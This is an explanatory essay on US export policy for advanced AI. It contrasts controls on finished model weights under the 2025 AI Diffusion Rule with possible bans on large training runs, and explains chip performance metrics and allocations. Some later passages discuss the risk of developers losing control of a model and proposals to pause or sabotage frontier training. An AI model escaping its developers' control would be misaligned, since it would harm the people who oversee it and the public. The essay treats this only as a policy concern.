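# Controlling AI Model Weights or Controlling Training Runs in US Export Policy

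## Chips, training runs, weights and what export law can reach

The United States uses export controls to limit which foreign companies and governments can obtain goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and runs these controls, which have covered the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) since October 2022. The chips matter because buyers can use them to make AI models. An AI model is a program whose abilities depend on a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that computers work out in training.

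If a company outside the United States wants to buy 50,000 American AI chips, the US government can refuse the sale, approve it without conditions, or approve it with conditions. The conditions could restrict what the company trains on the chips, for example by forbidding training runs above a certain size, or they could instead restrict only where the resulting weights may go. Training takes place inside a foreign data center over weeks or months, while the weights are a file that the company can create in one country and send to another within hours.

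### How a training run produces weights

A developer first designs the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and writes it in code. At this stage the output is close to meaningless, according to the preamble of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The developer then trains the model on large quantities of data. For a language model, the data are mostly text, and the usual task is to predict the next piece of each passage. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The computers repeat this across all the data to produce the final weights.

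Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and computing power as the technical inputs to training, all of which require skilled people, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The computing needed for a training run depends on the number of weights, the volume of data, how often the developer reuses the data and the training method. Better methods produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing, so any legal threshold based on computing alone will tend to become outdated.

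Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, normally on a much smaller set of examples, to add a skill or change its behavior. Because it adjusts the weights, fine-tuning is also a training run, though it usually takes far less computing power than the original training. Inference means running the model on a user's input to produce an output, without changing the weights. A developer can run many copies at once, so inference for a popular model can also take a great deal of computing power. The same chips can do all of this work, so an official who sees only a shipment of chips cannot tell whether the buyer means to train a new model or run an old one.

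People who use a model over the internet get its outputs, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. They also avoid the cost of training, which is large and rising. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say the cost of the most advanced models is growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and judge such models too expensive for most states to replicate.

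The weights file is small by comparison. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it. BIS also treated the weights as the valuable part because developers often publish their basic architectures and supporting code, and when they don't, a rival may find it much easier to reverse-engineer these than to train new weights. Anyone who steals the weights can copy them and send them anywhere immediately.

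Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share and can be used by one person without leaving less for others. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, that a large cluster of them draws enough power to be noticeable, and that a seller can deny them to a buyer. This is a good argument for controlling hardware first, but a weaker guide to what a government should do once the hardware has left the country. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that some specialized models, including military ones, could be dangerous while needing little computing power. Controls that apply only to large amounts of computing will miss these models.

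### Measuring chips and training runs

Export rules use different measures for chips and training runs, and the two are easy to confuse. Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how fast a chip can calculate. Training operations are the total number of calculations used to train a model. The AI Diffusion Rule set its base threshold for weights at 10^26 training operations.

The legal definition of TPP comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It takes the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, doubles it, and multiplies the result by the bit length of the numbers that the chip is multiplying. The doubling follows an industry habit of counting one multiply-and-add as two operations. In practice, then:

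TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia released in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

Bit length is in the formula because a chip can usually work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a score based on speed alone would depend on the manufacturer's choice of number format. With bit length included, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800. The definition also counts only dense calculations, in which the chip does every multiplication, while advertised speeds often assume that the chip can skip half of them. NVIDIA, for instance, gives a speed of a billion billion operations a second for a linked group of 256 H100s, but that is for sparse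 calculations at 8 bits. It works out to about 3,900 trillion per chip. Halving that once for dense calculation and again for 16-bit numbers gives about 980 trillion, close to the 989 trillion used to calculate the H100's TPP.

Since October 2023, a data-center chip has fallen into the strictest control category if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A TPP of 1,600 is enough if the chip's performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of its advanced processing silicon in square millimeters, reaches 5.92. The density test covers small but efficient chips that a buyer could join in large numbers. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the H100 and its successor, the H200, as exceeding the thresholds by almost ten times. That fits the 1,600 threshold, but the H100's TPP is only a little over three times the 4,800 threshold.

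Chip speed and training operations meet in a simple formula:

training time = training operations ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory and from one another. If the 50,000 chips in the example are H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, together they would perform 50,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or roughly 2 × 10^19, operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 5 million seconds, or 58 days. At 30 percent of rated speed, it would take 78 days.

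A buyer with fewer chips could complete the same run by taking longer. At 40 percent utilization, 8,000 H100s would finish it in about a year and 1,000 would need eight years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. A cap on the number of chips therefore slows a buyer down and, if it is tight enough, makes the largest runs pointless, but it does not prohibit any particular use of them. An inspector who knows only how many chips a company owns can use the formula to calculate the most it could have computed in a given period, but cannot tell whether it ran one large training run, hundreds of small ones or inference.

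### The vocabulary of export law

BIS works mainly through the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Most of the regulations' terms describe an item that moves or changes hands, so they fit chips well and a file of weights fairly well. A training run is harder to fit because it is something people do with items they already have.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an **export** as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so sending a file abroad over the internet can be an export. The definition also covers a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, which is a "deemed export" to that person's country.

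A **reexport** is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. If a distributor in one Asian country sells American chips to a buyer in a neighboring one, US law still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its guidance on reexports that a US-origin item covered by the regulations stays covered however many times it is resold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an **in-country transfer** as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. This is often a sale, but chips that never leave their racks can also be transferred if their owner puts them to a different use. For anyone who wants to regulate training, this may be the most useful phrase in the regulations, because it gives export law some control over what happens after delivery.

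A **licence** is permission from BIS for a transaction that the rules would otherwise prohibit. To find out whether a shipment needs one, an exporter looks up the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that groups items by type and capability, then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A **licence exception** allows an exporter who meets its conditions to ship without applying for a licence.

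Where a licence is necessary, the rules also determine how officials review the application. Under a **presumption of denial**, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a reason not to, whereas case-by-case review has no default answer. A BIS rule of January 15 moved exports of the H200 and less powerful chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). Its conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments at half the number of the same product sold to American customers. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when refusal is not the default. The presumption evidently deters companies from applying, so a count of refused licences would understate its effect.

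An **end-use control** requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, even if the destination would not normally require one. It generally depends on what the exporter knows. A recent example is the remote-access rule of November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as applying when an exporter knows that chips will go into a data center supplying significant computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. The rule also applies to later changes of use, even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

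The **foreign direct product rule** extends US export law to goods that a foreign factory makes with specified American technology, software or equipment. It covers chips such as Nvidia's H100, which is designed in the United States but made by a Taiwanese company, even when they ship directly from Taiwan to a third country. BIS extended the advanced-chip version of the rule worldwide in January 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that the agency kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while removing most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

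### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to China. It cited military modernization, weapons design and mass surveillance, and considered even small quantities of chips useful to a foreign military or intelligence service. A year later it simplified the technical test by adopting the TPP and density thresholds, and extended the licence requirement to other countries that raised concerns about national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, apart from close US partners. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, and a presumption of approval for most other buyers that needed a licence. It also closed a route through foreign subsidiaries by requiring any company with its headquarters or ultimate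 parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country to have a licence for the most capable chips, wherever it took delivery. Neither round of controls covered model weights.

Rules of this kind determine whether the company's order for 50,000 chips can ship, but they put far fewer limits on what it may do with the chips afterwards. US policy has three main ways to deal with that. **Control of weights** does not restrict training, but requires a licence before the weights of the most capable closed models can be transferred. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose this approach in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced. **A ban on training runs** would forbid the company to carry out a training computation above a set size, whoever ended up with the weights. **Limits on access to computing power** restrict who may use the chips, including customers who rent them remotely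 from another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, takes this approach.

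## The case for controlling finished weights, and why the 2025 rule did so

The case for controlling weights starts from US officials' fear that a hostile army, intelligence service or terrorist group will get a model that can help it run cyberattacks or make a biological weapon. To use such a model freely, such a group would need the finished weights. Officials do not object to foreign data centers as such. A rule on weights takes effect when someone tries to transfer them, so companies can still train a model and keep it, or pay to use someone else's over the internet.

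The AI Diffusion Rule was the first US export rule to control finished model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on January 15, 2025 and gave exporters until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal opinion from the audit office of Congress. No company ever had to obtain a licence for weights, so the only evidence of how the system would have worked is the rule's text and the explanation BIS published with it.

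### Which models the rule covered

BIS added a new entry, ECCN 4E091, to its list of controlled items. The entry covers the parameters, defined as every value a model learns in training, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. It excludes published weights and the weights of closed models no more capable than the best published one.

In January 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that the computing for a 10^26-operation training run would cost more than $100 million and the hardware probably $1 billion. He was speaking in ChinaTalk's panel discussion *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, recorded as the rule came out.

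The Bureau of Industry and Security set out how to count the operations. In its worked example, a simple network reads one piece of training data and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes twice as many steps. That makes six operations per weight for each piece of data:

training operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

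A language model with 500 billion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens, which are short chunks of text. The formula assumes that a model uses every weight in every calculation, so a model that uses only some of its weights at a time would need more tokens to reach that total. Developers had to count the operations used for fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and clean data.

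Many developers train new models partly on text written by older models. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the older model's weights were unpublished too, the operations used to train it also counted. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of them use unpublished text from its own older model, which has unpublished weights and took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the new model falls under the control even though its own training run was well below the threshold.

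BIS did not explain this provision, but its purpose is fairly clear. Without it, a developer could have trained a very large model, kept it in the United States, and exported a smaller model that had learned from it. The provision would also have applied to a foreign company that trained a model on answers bought from a closed American model. If the American model was over the threshold and supplied enough of the data, the foreign company's model would have been over it too, however small it was.

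BIS called training operations "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It cited a general consensus that, for a given architecture, more computing goes with better performance. It also noted that developers set a computing budget before they start, so a company would usually have known in advance whether its model would need a licence. Under a test based on the model's capabilities, the company would have found out only after paying for the training.

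### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement in 4E091 applied to every country, but BIS lifted most of the burden from close partners through a licence exception named Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The exception listed 18 partners besides the United States: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. BIS chose places where governments had taken steps to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and where it expected companies to use advanced models in ways that served American interests.

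A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country could receive covered weights without applying for a licence. It could keep them in any country except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, provided the building met BIS's security conditions. The company's nationality therefore mattered more than where it kept the weights. For example, a Japanese company could have stored an American model's weights in a secure data center in Brazil, but the Tokyo branch of a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to receive them.

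BIS also waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent employees of companies from the United States and the 18 partners, so an American developer would not have needed a licence to let an Indian engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights. Developers from other countries got no such waiver.

The preamble gives two different accounts of how officials would have reviewed the remaining applications. One passage applies a presumption of denial to every application involving weights. Another applies it only to destinations off the list, with a presumption of approval for those on it. The regulatory text at the end of the document, which carries the legal force, matches neither account. It sets a presumption of denial for end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the listed places, and no presumption for anyone else.

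The difference would have mattered in a few unusual cases. A German company that wanted to keep weights in Shanghai could not have used the licence exception and would have had to apply. Because the company was German, though, the text, read literally, did not require officials to start from a presumption of refusal. They could still have refused, and presumably would have. A Brazilian or Indian company would have needed a licence wherever it meant to store the weights, and BIS would have refused unless the company could show a good reason not to.

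### Security conditions for storage abroad

Even a company from a listed country lost the licence exception if it stored the weights somewhere insecure. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the security conditions for storage from three paragraphs of its guidelines for approved data centers.

The paragraph on the building and its systems required operators to meet the security controls that the US government demands of cloud services for its most sensitive unclassified data, and to have an accredited outside assessor attest to this every year. It also banned windows in server rooms and required guards to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

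Another paragraph required operators to store the weights on devices that no other organization used. Operators also had to determine the data rate needed by each connection that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, and cap the connection at that rate. If the whole file could be extracted at that rate within six months, the operator had to narrow the connection to a well-defined interface, such as one that only answers users' questions. For a 5.6-terabyte weights file, the size of Kimi K3's, this extra requirement would have applied from about 355 kilobytes a second. A single user reading text answers uses a tiny fraction of that, but a busy service with thousands of users would easily exceed it.

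The remaining conditions required operators to vet everyone with unescorted access and run a program to detect insider threats. Operators also had to turn away anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. Former employees of companies from such countries needed extra vetting.

BIS gave operators until January 15, 2026 to comply with all these requirements, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. On ChinaTalk, Heim called explicit security requirements for model weights unprecedented. They also applied only abroad. In the podcast interview *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), Heim pointed out that moving something within the United States is not an export, so BIS could not use the rule to impose the same conditions at home, where developers train and run most of the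 leading models. An American company would thus have had to protect a copy of its weights in Norway to a standard that no export rule required for the original in Virginia.

### Weights made abroad on American chips

A licence requirement for exports is enough to cover a model trained in California. But if the company in the earlier example, which wants to buy 50,000 American chips, trains its own model in its own country, the weights will never have been in the United States. BIS wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule to cover such weights.

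Such rules were written for factories, so BIS treated a data center as the plant, the chips and servers as its "major components", and the weights as the product. If a data center outside the United States produced a model using advanced chips subject to US export law, and the model met the 4E091 definition, its weights were also subject to that law anywhere in the world. A developer could not avoid this by fine-tuning the model afterwards on older or uncontrolled chips.

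BIS judged that a training run of 10^26 operations required advanced chips, and found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. If both were true, the rule would have covered nearly every large closed model in the world, except those trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction.

Coming under US law did not in itself create a need for a licence, as BIS took care to say. That depended on what the developer did next. Suppose the company is Brazilian and trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on its own cluster:

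- It needs no weights licence to train the model, because nothing has been exported, reexported or transferred.
- It can run the model at home and sell access to it over the internet, again without a licence.
- If it copies the weights to a data center in Chile, that is a reexport. It needs a licence, and BIS presumes denial.
- If it sells a copy to another company in Brazil, the end user changes. That is an in-country transfer, with the same result.
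- If it lets an Argentine engineer on its staff handle the weights, it probably needs a licence for that too, since the waiver for employees covers only companies from the listed countries.

The central difference between a weights rule and a training ban is that only the ban makes the training itself illegal. The Brazilian company would break a ban as soon as its computation passed the permitted size, even if the weights never left the building and nobody used them. Under 4E091, it could finish the run and keep the weights. BIS did attach training limits to some of its chip approvals, but those were conditions on the hardware and not part of the control on weights.

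Which approach is better depends partly on whom the US government distrusts. If it fears that a reasonably friendly company will have its model stolen, or will sell it to somebody dangerous, a weights rule targets the right event, the transfer of the model. The rule does much less if it distrusts the developer itself, or the government that can give the developer orders, because they already have the model by the time the rule applies. The storage conditions would not have helped either, because they came with the licence exception, and a company that never moves its weights does not need one.

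BIS took the same view of training inside the United States, treating the training run mainly as a sign that an export might follow. It added a "red flag" for American cloud companies that help train a covered model for a customer with a foreign parent outside the listed countries. The company could still do the work, but it was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to. BIS warned that a company that did not ask might have aided and abetted a violation if the weights were then exported unlawfully.

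### How the chip allocations fitted in

A control on finished weights would have been weak if any company could buy enough chips to train its own model. BIS therefore used chip controls to limit what companies in most of the world could train, and 4E091 to limit where the finished weights could go. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* described this as a "chokepoint" strategy, in which the government controls what a developer cannot do without.

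The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave countries that were neither listed partners nor under an arms embargo several ways to buy advanced chips. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders needed licences, which BIS would review with a presumption of approval until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP. After that, it would refuse them. A government could have doubled its country's allocation by giving Washington suitable security assurances.

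The country allocation is almost exactly 50,000 H100s, so the company in the example would have used up its country's three-year share with one order. That many chips would still make a large machine. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy analyst who also took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, compared it with the newly installed system at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has about 44,000 processors and was then the fastest supercomputer in the United States.

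A company that wanted more could apply to become a validated end user, which meant letting BIS examine its security, ownership and customers. Each validated company had its own allocation in each country where BIS had approved it. These allocations did not count against the country's total, and they grew every quarter until 2027. The last column below converts the allocations into H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each.

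| Period | Allocation per company and country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
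| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the total number of chips a company could have installed by that date. BIS said the figures represented clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The starting point looks about right, because the allocation reaches 100,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and in January of that year Heim mentioned Elon Musk's recently announced cluster of 100,000 H100s as an example of the newest and largest clusters.

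A company a year behind the frontier could still train a model above the weights threshold, however. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 40,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about 73 days, and the 320,000 allowed in 2027 would take about nine. From the first quarter on, a validated company would therefore have had ample hardware to train a covered model, and the allocations rose eightfold while the threshold in 4E091 stayed the same. The allocations capped how far such a company could advance in a given year, but only a limit on training or a control on the finished weights could address the models it could make within that cap.

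Companies from the United States and the 18 partners had a more generous version of the scheme. One approval let them build in any number of countries, but they could place no more than a quarter of their computing power outside the listed countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country off the list. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Heim thought the listed countries, and the United States in particular, already had well over the required shares of the world's AI computing, so the limits would mostly have preserved the existing pattern.

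### The reasons BIS gave

BIS's first argument was that weights are the part of a model that an adversary lacks, because the architecture and code are easier to get and training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips. Since the United States already restricted the chips, stealing or buying finished weights was the obvious way around that restriction. Heim made the same point on ChinaTalk, saying that anyone who steals the weights no longer needs the chips used to train them. This is a strong argument for adding weights to an existing chip control. It is less useful for deciding what to do if the chip control fails, because an adversary with enough chips can train its own weights.

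BIS's next reason was that weights cannot be recalled because they are so easy to copy. If a terrorist group obtained them even once, BIS wrote, it could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. BIS used this reasoning to justify its presumption of denial, since mistakenly approving the export of a single copy may mean losing control of the model altogether, rather than losing a known quantity of computing, as with a shipment of chips.

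The same reasoning can support a stricter policy than the one BIS chose. If one leak is irreversible, every extra place that holds a dangerous model adds to the risk, and it is safest to have fewer such places. A weights rule limits the number of copies but allows new models to be trained. BIS knowingly accepted some of this risk. It wrote that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, increases the danger of theft even when the recipient is a trusted company in an allied country.

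BIS drew the line at 10^26 and not lower because companies around the world already stored models below that level and foreign developers were supplying them, so a licence requirement would have been a burden with no benefit. BIS said that some of these models had already shown worrying capabilities. Its technical experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities considerably easier, and BIS wanted the control in place before those models spread. It also expected foreign developers to keep releasing stronger models. Any fixed line loses its value as the rest of the world catches up, and BIS presented the control as a way to make advanced AI spread in stages, so that governments would have time to study the risks of each generation and developers could work on protections before the weights went abroad.

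BIS also wanted foreign customers to keep their access to American models. It placed no new restrictions on access through applications and APIs, which let other companies' software send questions to a model and receive answers. A hospital in Kenya could use the most advanced American model on the day of its release without holding the weights. American developers could also keep copies of their models in secure facilities abroad to serve nearby customers faster. BIS thought that US leadership in AI might require this.

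The ChinaTalk panel was less sure that customers would see online access as an adequate substitute. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, suggested that it answered the complaint that Washington was holding back other countries' economies. The host, Jordan Schneider, replied that it might simply give the United States an off switch. Heim granted that on-demand access can be cut off, and compared it to the banking system. This is an advantage for Washington, which cannot take back a file once it has been exported, but it may lead a foreign government to decide that it needs its own model. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security said that the rule as a whole risked eroding trust in American technology, although she doubted that other countries would pay what it would take to replace the chips.

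### Why BIS did not forbid the training itself

In the preamble, BIS never weighs an outright ban on large training runs. It moves directly from the dangers of advanced models to two tools, controls on chips and controls on weights, and says that the structure of AI models and industry trends make both effective. Neither Heim nor Egan raised a ban in the interview, nor did anyone on the ChinaTalk panel. Any explanation of why BIS left out a ban is therefore inference.

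Heim thought the choice of export controls reflected the tools at hand. He told Frazier and colleagues that, of the three ingredients of AI, only computing power involves a physical product that the government can readily control. He described BIS as the country's AI agency: "Not the one we want, but it's the one we got." An agency whose powers concern exports, reexports and transfers will naturally look for something that crosses a border or changes hands, as a file of weights does and a computation does not.

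Banning large training runs everywhere, including in Britain and Japan, would also have conflicted with BIS's stated goals. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem, which is much closer to the rule's stated purpose than halting foreign development. BIS hoped that partners would build large data centers and that companies elsewhere would train any model short of the frontier.

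BIS may also have thought that a ban would add little. It already presumed denial for exports of the most capable chips to arms-embargoed countries, and it was willing to let companies train models in the 18 partner countries. In the remaining countries, the allocations were supposed to keep clusters a year behind, and BIS could attach conditions to the chips it approved.

This reasoning depends on a developer's chip count remaining a good guide to what it can make, and that was already in some doubt when the rule came out. Egan mentioned reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model, released a few weeks earlier, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips for roughly $6 million. Heim replied that such efficiency gains might just be the normal trend, and that developers with more chips would benefit from them too. But a company that needed only a tenth of the usual operations could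 have come close to the frontier on the chips BIS allowed it. It might also have stayed below 10^26 operations, in which case the rule would not have controlled its weights.

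## The case for forbidding large training runs

People who want to forbid large training runs think governments should act before a dangerous model exists. A rule on weights does not stop a company from making one. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Brazilian company in the earlier example could have trained its model without a weights licence.

As an export rule, a ban would forbid anyone who buys or rents American chips from using them for a training run above a set number of operations, regardless of who would hold the weights afterwards. A company would not be exempt if it secured its data center or promised to keep the model in its own country. It could still train smaller models, and it could run models of any size that others had trained, because inference does not change the weights.

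The limit would have to apply to all the computing used to train a model, rather than to each session. Otherwise a company could stop just short of the limit, save the weights and resume a week later, or do half the training on its own chips and half on rented ones. ECCN 4E091 dealt with part of this problem by counting fine-tuning towards the total, and a ban would need a similar provision.

Choosing the compute ceiling is harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 training operations as a typical first ceiling in regulatory proposals, a tenth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in six days. Even 1,700 H100s, roughly what BIS would have let a single buyer receive each year without a licence, would take less than six months. A ban at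 that level would therefore restrict companies whose orders BIS had considered too small to require a licence.

Because training keeps getting more efficient, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit on training operations, using tests of new models as a guide. If developers learned to match an existing model with a quarter of the operations, for example, the panel could cut a limit of 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights would instead have risen as better open models came out, because BIS wanted to control only what an adversary could not already download. A training ban is meant to keep developers from building models above a certain level of ability, so more efficient training is a reason to lower its limit.

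### Licence conditions, end-use controls and hardware limits

BIS could write the limit into a chip licence, approving the 50,000 chips on condition that the company, and any customer who rented them, kept each training run below a certain number of operations. This is probably the simplest form of ban, since BIS could adapt the condition to each buyer and refuse the next order if the company broke it.

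But a ban that relied on licence conditions would miss every company that can buy its chips without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips is gone. PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide.

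A general end-use control would cover those companies too. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, such controls can apply even to items on no control list. BIS could require a licence for any chip whose seller knows the buyer plans a training run above the limit, and then refuse it. A buyer that changed its plans after delivery might also be liable, since a new end use within the same country can count as a transfer.

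The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had an end-use control on supercomputers in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS asked whether ordinary commercial data centers were increasingly meeting its definition of a supercomputer. That definition depends on the machine, which a seller can usually describe, whereas a training ban would depend on what the buyer later did with the machine, which the seller may have no way of knowing. A training ban would also test the limits of BIS's legal authority.

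The remaining option is to build the limit into the hardware. In the same October 2023 rule, BIS asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining enough controlled chips to train large models "with capabilities of concern". It suggested that chips with such a limit could be exempt from the export controls. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips. The chips could communicate quickly with one another, but the product would limit data passing in or out to one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key held in tamper-proof silicon, so that a buyer could not simply add more chips to the set.

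This would work because chips that train a model together must constantly share their adjustments to the weights. For a model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, every full round of adjustments is a terabyte of data, which would take nearly 17 minutes to send at one gigabyte a second. Over 100,000 rounds, the transfers alone would take more than three years, unless the developer found a way to send less. A single set of 256 H100s at 40 percent of rated speed would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations, though it could finish a run of 3 × 10^24 in a year. BIS meant to allow runs of that smaller size, and wrote that buyers would keep the ability to train "at a small or medium scale".

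BIS asked how soon companies could bring such products to market, what they would cost, whether anyone would buy them and how hard they would be to circumvent. It took comments until January 17, 2024, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Comment Period for BIS Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Items Export Controls Rules* (2024). The changes to the chip controls that BIS set out a year later in the AI Diffusion Rule did not include such an exemption.

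*The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of policy ideas, also describes a meter in each chip that counts operations and stops the chip after a certain amount of use. A simple meter cannot distinguish training from inference. To rule out a 10^26-operation run on 50,000 H100s, the meters would have to stop every chip after 58 days at 40 percent of rated speed, even if the company had used them only to answer customers' questions. The company would then need a new authorization to continue.

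*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-resistant hardware and the enforcement of computing limits as unsolved technical problems. It also warns that governments could use monitoring hardware to spy on people using the chips legitimately. A government that wanted a ban soon would have to rely on licence conditions or an end-use control, both of which depend on somebody noticing the run.

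### The argument for acting before a model exists

Supporters of an international limit make the fullest case for a ban, though they are addressing a different problem from the one US export officials usually face. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, propose a "Compute Pause Button" to temporarily halt all training above a threshold worldwide. They take most of their mechanisms from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. These include export controls, limits on chip production, a global register of chips, and hardware limits much like those BIS asked about. They aim to make dangerous development "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible".

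Supporters of forbidding large training runs mainly argue that nobody can tell in advance everything a new model will be able to do. Developers can test a finished model for particular dangers, but Al Ramiah and colleagues say such tests "fail to address unknown failure modes". Supporters accept that the amount of computing used in training is only an indirect measure of risk, but an official can set a limit on it before training starts.

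The case for forbidding large training runs is strongest if the danger is that developers will lose control of a model. Such a model could do harm as soon as its developer runs it, even if the weights never leave the developer's computers, so a licence requirement for moving them would come too late or never apply. If the danger is instead that a terrorist group will get hold of stolen weights, good security might be enough.

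Even then, a ban would avoid the need to vet staff or guard a server room for any model it prevented, because a model that was never trained cannot be stolen. It would also cover models whose developers intend to publish the weights, which 4E091 did not control once they were public.

Like Sastry and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to act on chips because governments can restrict and trace them. This argument, too, supports denying chips to a buyer more strongly than controlling what the buyer computes.

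The case for a ban is also somewhat weaker for an American export rule than for a treaty. A treaty would also bind American developers, so if it worked, nobody would have new models above the limit. An export rule would stop the Brazilian company while a competitor in California could still train a larger model, which a thief could steal instead.

A supporter of the export version must therefore argue either that foreign training is more dangerous than American training, or that having fewer developers helps even if the most advanced ones continue. The second claim is easier to defend, because each additional developer adds another chance of theft or accident. But it is also more modest, and foreign governments may suspect that the policy is really meant to protect American companies from competition.

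Some people who take the loss of control seriously prefer other measures. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary pauses by companies can end the race for military and economic advantage. They want governments to track advanced chips, keep them from terrorists and small hostile states, and protect the weights of the most advanced models. They expect rival powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, for example by covertly degrading a training run. They too would intervene during training in the most extreme cases, but they rely on the fear of an attack rather than on the common rules and inspections that Al Ramiah and colleagues favor.

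### How close US rules have come to a ban

US officials have asked for information about foreign training runs and have tried to restrict some of them, but they have not imposed a general limit.

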